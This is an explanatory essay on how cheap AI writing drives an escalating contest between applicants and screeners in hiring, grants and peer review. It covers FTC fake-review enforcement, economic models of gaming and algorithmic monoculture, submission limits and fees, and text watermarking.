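A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect on 21 October 2024 bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection to the company. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a guide from the law firm KJK, describes continuing enforcement. A real customer who uses a chatbot to describe a real experience doesn't break this rule just by using AI, so Spero goes too far in calling AI-generated reviews illegal under federal law.

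The FTC was slow to start enforcing the rule. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, its first public step under the rule, according to Inside Privacy. In 2026 it filed a court complaint against Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties partly for alleged violations of the rule.

Before that, the FTC had also acted against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in its 2024 complaint that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool had little or no legitimate use. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

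In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set that order aside entirely with Rytr's consent. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency argues that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews or that Rytr knew of any deception. It adds that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

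The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness, although an honest customer is unlikely to need thousands of reviews. Banning one company's tool would also have achieved little, since any general chatbot can write a review. Fox Rothschild (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from policing technology that people could misuse to policing the publication of fake reviews. That approach fits the distinction between polishing a review and inventing one, but investigators must show that a reviewer never had the experience they describe. Platforms hold most of the purchase and account records that could help prove this.

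## Why writers and screeners keep escalating

When applications take less effort to write, people send more of them, and readers have less time for each. Employers and funders then use software to sort them, and applicants start writing for the software. Readers add new checks, which applicants also learn to pass with AI. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, which makes the cycle hard to stop.

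The early steps happen because readers have less time for each application as the number of applications grows. Someone with 20 hours to read can give 12 minutes each to 100 applications, but only 72 seconds each to 1,000. At 72 seconds, a reader is less likely to notice careful work, so applicants have less reason to do it.

Software can save readers some of this time, but they can lose it again if easier writing leads to more submissions. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journal publishing, shows that AI checks speed up reviewing only if they save more human work than the extra submissions create. For example, if software cuts the time per document from 12 minutes to 8, readers will still be busier than before if submissions rise by more than 50%.

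An applicant who gives up AI while everyone else keeps using it mostly just falls behind. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models this as an arms race among applicants for pre-doctoral research jobs. Each has good reason to use AI, but competition erases the gains, and they all have to do more to keep their relative position.

### Which steps researchers have measured

| Step | Hiring | Grants | Papers and peer review |
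|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes the writing | Measured | Estimated from vocabulary | Estimated from vocabulary and with detectors |
| More documents arrive | Counted, AI's share unknown | Counted, AI's share unknown | Counted, partly traced to AI text |
| Each gets less attention | Estimated on one site | Fewer discussed at the NIH | Inferred from reviewers' workload |
| Software does more of the sorting | Surveys, which disagree | Documented at one foundation | Mostly inferred |
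| Writers aim at the software | Experiments and some real résumés | Inferred | Inferred |
| Readers add checks | Surveys | Documented | Documented |

The best evidence that AI increases the number of submissions comes from the journal Organization Science, where they rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited by Lawford (2026) in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. Most of the increase was in manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review. The higher total suggests that AI led authors to submit papers they otherwise wouldn't have. Submissions to ICML more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) names faster writing with AI as one reason, but doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

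Automated sorting of papers is less common than the amount of AI reviewing might suggest. AAAI gave every paper in full review an AI report, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes these reports as additional input for people, alongside human reviews.

The links between the steps are harder to document than the steps themselves. An employer may buy screening software because applications have multiplied, or because it has cut its recruiting staff. The caption-writing experiment supports one link, since people who expected ChatGPT to grade them pasted in text twice as often. No study has followed one group of employers and applicants through the whole cycle.

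The steps can also happen out of order. On Freelancer.com, employers gave tailored letters less weight as soon as the AI writing tool launched, although Cui and colleagues found no surge in applications at that point. Cover letters can lose value even where the number of applications stays the same.

### Differences in the ability to game a measure

Three theories help explain why readers find it hard to stay ahead. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that people differ in two hidden ways. One is the "natural action", η, which in this setting is how good a person's letter would be if nothing depended on it. The other is gaming ability, γ, which is how much the person can improve the letter when something does. The reader sees only the result:

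x = η + m × β × γ

Here β is the weight the reader gives the letter, m is how easy such letters generally are to manipulate, and η is what the reader wants to know.

A letter is more informative when less depends on it. Suppose m is 1, Ana's natural letter deserves a 6 and she has no gaming ability, while Ben's deserves a 5 and his gaming ability is 2. If the reader gives letters a weight of 1, Ben's rises to 7 and beats Ana's. If the weight is 0.4, Ben has less reason to polish his letter, so it rises only to 5.8 and stays below Ana's.

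Gaming does damage because some people are better at it than others. If everyone were equally good at it, the reader could subtract its effect. The same is true in the model from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*.

The same equation shows how a reader and applicants might keep adjusting to each other. In Frankel and Kartik's main example, m is 1 and the two traits are unrelated and vary equally. A reader who learned from letters written when nobody was gaming them starts with a weight of 1. Applicants respond by gaming their letters, and the new data then justify a weight of only 0.5. At that weight applicants game less, so the next data justify 0.8, and the two rounds after that justify 0.61 and 0.73.

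In this example, the weight settles at about 0.68, so escalation stops by itself if the technology stays the same. But if a better chatbot doubles m, the adjustment starts again and the weight settles at 0.5.

The reader can do slightly better by committing in advance to a weight of 0.59, which is lower than the data justify. This reduces gaming enough to cut the average squared error from about 0.32 to 0.29, compared with 1 if the reader ignored the letters. The commitment is hard to keep because, once the letters have arrived, a weight of 0.74 would give a smaller error. Competition makes it harder still, since an employer who deliberately underuses information may lose good applicants to a rival.

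These results assume that the reader doesn't value gaming ability. If the job involves writing with AI, a skilfully generated letter is useful evidence. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows more generally that as manipulation gets easier or the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. It also shows that letting more people see someone's actions can make those actions less informative to existing observers. Each employer may therefore learn less from a public profile read by thousands of employers than from one written for a few.

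### Applicants who know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when a reader announces a rule and applicants adjust to it. In their example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

In the model, applicants know the rule, and the reader knows how much effort it takes them to change their applications. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so an applicant will make any change that gets them accepted and takes less than 2 units of effort. The reader can allow for this by setting a higher standard.

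Suppose software scores letters from 0 to 100, and qualified applicants would score above 60 without gaming it. Suppose also that gaming is worth the effort only for applicants who need fewer than 20 extra points to pass. If the pass mark is 60, anyone who would otherwise score above 40 can pass. The employer should therefore set it at 80, so that only applicants who would otherwise score above 60 find it worthwhile to reach the mark.

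| Cost of an extra point | Most points worth adding | Pass mark that lets in only the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 100 | None on this scale |

As AI makes each point easier to gain, the employer has to keep raising the pass mark, until even a perfect score no longer shows that an applicant is qualified. The higher mark also creates extra work for qualified people. With a pass mark of 80, someone who deserves a 65 has to put 1.5 units of effort into improving a letter that was already good enough.

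The method also works only if raising a score takes everyone similar effort, so unequal gaming ability is a problem here too. If a paid chatbot halves the effort for some applicants, a pass mark of 80 lets in some of its users who started at 45. Raising the mark to 100 would shut out a qualified person who started at 70 and doesn't have the chatbot.

Keeping the screening rule secret is only a partial defence, because it can leak, and outsiders can often work it out from who gets accepted. Applicants also act on guesses about the rule. For example, people presented themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor. Screeners can still benefit from anticipating this behaviour. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard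 gaming would be were partly wrong.

### Many employers with one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can make worse hires overall when each adopts a more accurate tool. In its model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. Independent rankings contain different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm misses can still get a job at the other. If both firms use the algorithm, they make the same mistakes.

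Suppose one of three candidates is a star. A firm's own ranking puts the star first 60% of the time and last otherwise, while the algorithm puts the star first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the star.

| | The other firm ranks candidates itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks candidates itself | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

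A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, the star applicant gets a job only 80% of the time, compared with 84% when neither does.

The loss is small in the researchers' examples too. It is about 4% in one with three candidates, and in another with three firms the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing an algorithm does no harm, or even helps, under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that a shared algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly if firms consider one another's likely choices instead of all interviewing the top scorers.

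Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against some of the criticism. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. They also suggest combining several algorithms into one, which would keep the benefit of different assessments, though it's unclear whether this is practical.

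A screener shared by many employers could encourage gaming in one way and discourage it in another. Applicants can tailor their letters more easily to one screener than to many. But sending more applications helps most when employers judge differently, because each application is then a fresh chance. If every employer used the same screener, a rejected applicant would gain little by sending the same letter to 200 others.

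### Limits and fees

Publishers have gone furthest in rationing submissions. Lawford reports that arXiv, a large online archive of research papers, has accepted only two papers per submitter each calendar month since 1 October 2026, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory will limit authors to three submissions a year from January 2027.

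A limit can improve quality as well as reduce volume, because authors have to choose. In Lawford's model, the values of an author's papers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the author knows which are best. An author with M papers who can send only K of them sends work with an average value of

1 − (K + 1) / (2 × (M + 1))

If an author has four papers and can submit only two, the average quality of the submissions is 0.70. If AI helps the author produce ten papers, the average rises to 0.86 because the author can pick the best two from a larger set. Without a limit, the average stays at 0.5 while the number of submissions rises from four to ten.

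The assumption that authors can rank their own papers has some support. Lawford cites a study in which ICML authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. They might still be far too optimistic about each paper. In another survey he cites, the typical author estimated a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%.

High submission limits stop extreme behaviour but don't affect the many people who send one or two more than before. The NIH has a limit of six applications a year, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that for 2027, ICLR capped submissions at 20 per author and CVPR, a computer vision conference, at 25. ICLR also set a separate limit for authors who have never published at a major venue, which protects reviewers but disadvantages newcomers.

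Cover letters used to show, among other things, that an applicant really wanted the job. A limit on applications could restore that signal, because someone who can apply for only ten jobs a month will choose the ones they want most. A single employer can't impose such a limit, because it doesn't control how often people apply elsewhere, but a large job site could. However, Freelancer.com's monthly limit on bids didn't preserve the value of tailored letters, so a limit may hold down volume without making letters informative again.

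Fees also make people more selective, and they can help pay for reading. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charge authors to submit a paper, typically about $143. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charge a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. A fee at one journal may lead authors to submit to another instead. Fourie shows that reviewers' total work falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that need fewer reviews per paper.

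A submission fee selects the people who most want to submit and can afford it, but they may not have the best work. In Lawford's model, suppose half of the authors are twice as sensitive to a fee as the others, and reviewers have time for an average of two papers per author. Once every author has eight papers to send, a fee high enough to keep submissions within that capacity stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything. IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a submission fee for 2026. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) supports such fees but acknowledges that they can shut out researchers with little funding.

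The objection is stronger for job applications, since unemployed people have the least money and need to apply most often. A limit is fairer because everyone gets the same number of attempts.

### Checks that don't depend on wording

Better prose doesn't help anyone pass a supervised test, explain their own project in an interview or prove that they bought the product they reviewed, so these checks remove most of the reward for polishing text. People may still cheat, but AI helps them much less if they need a stand-in or a real purchase to do it. ICML's hidden-phrase check also didn't depend on writing style, though it caught only reviewers who pasted in a model's output with little change.

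The main obstacle is that a person usually has to carry out the check. *Change the Funnel* proposes that an optional AI check first turn back papers that aren't ready, and that each remaining submission supply one of its authors as a reader. The number of readers would then grow with the number of papers, so a doubling in submissions wouldn't reduce the time for each. But authors whose papers fail before the final stage would get no written review. ICLR already asks for reviewers from each submission, but about a fifth of the 2026 submissions didn't supply any.

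### Watermarks from model providers

AI companies have begun to watermark their models' text. Google has done so for Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would do the same for Claude worldwide, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. About 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for watermarking text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

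Every illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph that contains eight such choices, seven of which match the key in the watermarked version. If each choice in a human text has an even chance of matching, at least seven of eight will match in about one text in 28, too often to justify accusing anyone. A 250-word letter would have about 36 choices at the same rate, and at least 32 would match by chance in only about one letter in a million. Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings, so the real error rates may differ.

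A watermark should be fairer than an AI-text detector to people who naturally write in a formal style, because detecting it doesn't depend on style. But an employer can't use it to work out how much of the thinking was the applicant's, or whether Claude wrote the letter or heavily edited it. A translation carries the mark too, so an applicant who wrote every sentence in Polish and had Claude translate the letter could look the same as someone who wrote nothing.

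Applicants can also avoid the watermark. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes it, and Anthropic's key can't identify text from other companies' models. If employers began rejecting marked letters, applicants would have a reason to run their letters through a second tool, which would be another round of escalation.

For now, most employers can't check a letter for Claude's mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says detection is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Some companies have access too, but only to check their own Claude output. Even with wider access, employers would learn little from a mark that most applicants' letters carried.

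### Readers who stop asking

The cycle can also end because readers stop asking for the document. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, make the strongest formal case for this. In their model, an employer can see credentials and work history but must judge other qualities from a document the applicant writes. Applicants differ in how easily they can inflate that document. As those differences grow, the rule that is best for society eventually chooses almost the same people as a rule that uses only credentials and work history. This holds for every way of scoring the document, so a better screener wouldn't help.

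Asking for letters that don't change who is hired wastes effort. If ten jobs are each worth 50 to the people who get them, applicants could in an extreme case spend nearly 500 in total on such letters. In this model, an employer that cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to stop asking for them. Real employers do have a reason, because they also pay to read or screen the letters.

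Qian and Yu recommend keeping written applications for some candidates. Under their best simple rule, employers hire people with strong credentials directly and let some of those just below the cutoff submit a demanding document. The standard must be high enough that faking the document wouldn't be worthwhile for a weak candidate, even one with excellent tools. This would keep a route open for some people with thin records, though fewer could use it as applicants came to differ more in their ability to game the document.

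The argument assumes that among people with the same credentials, skill at inflating a document is unrelated to ability. If better workers also use AI better, as some experts in the Prolific experiment seemed to, the document may remain useful. The argument also assumes that credentials are hard to fake. Dropping the letter helps less if applicants then put the same effort into embellishing their résumés.

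Even so, the case is convincing for cover letters, because employers can check a work history and interview shortlisted applicants. It is weaker for grants, because the proposal contains the idea the funder is paying for. And an editor can't stop asking for reviews without giving up the expert judgement that peer review exists to provide.
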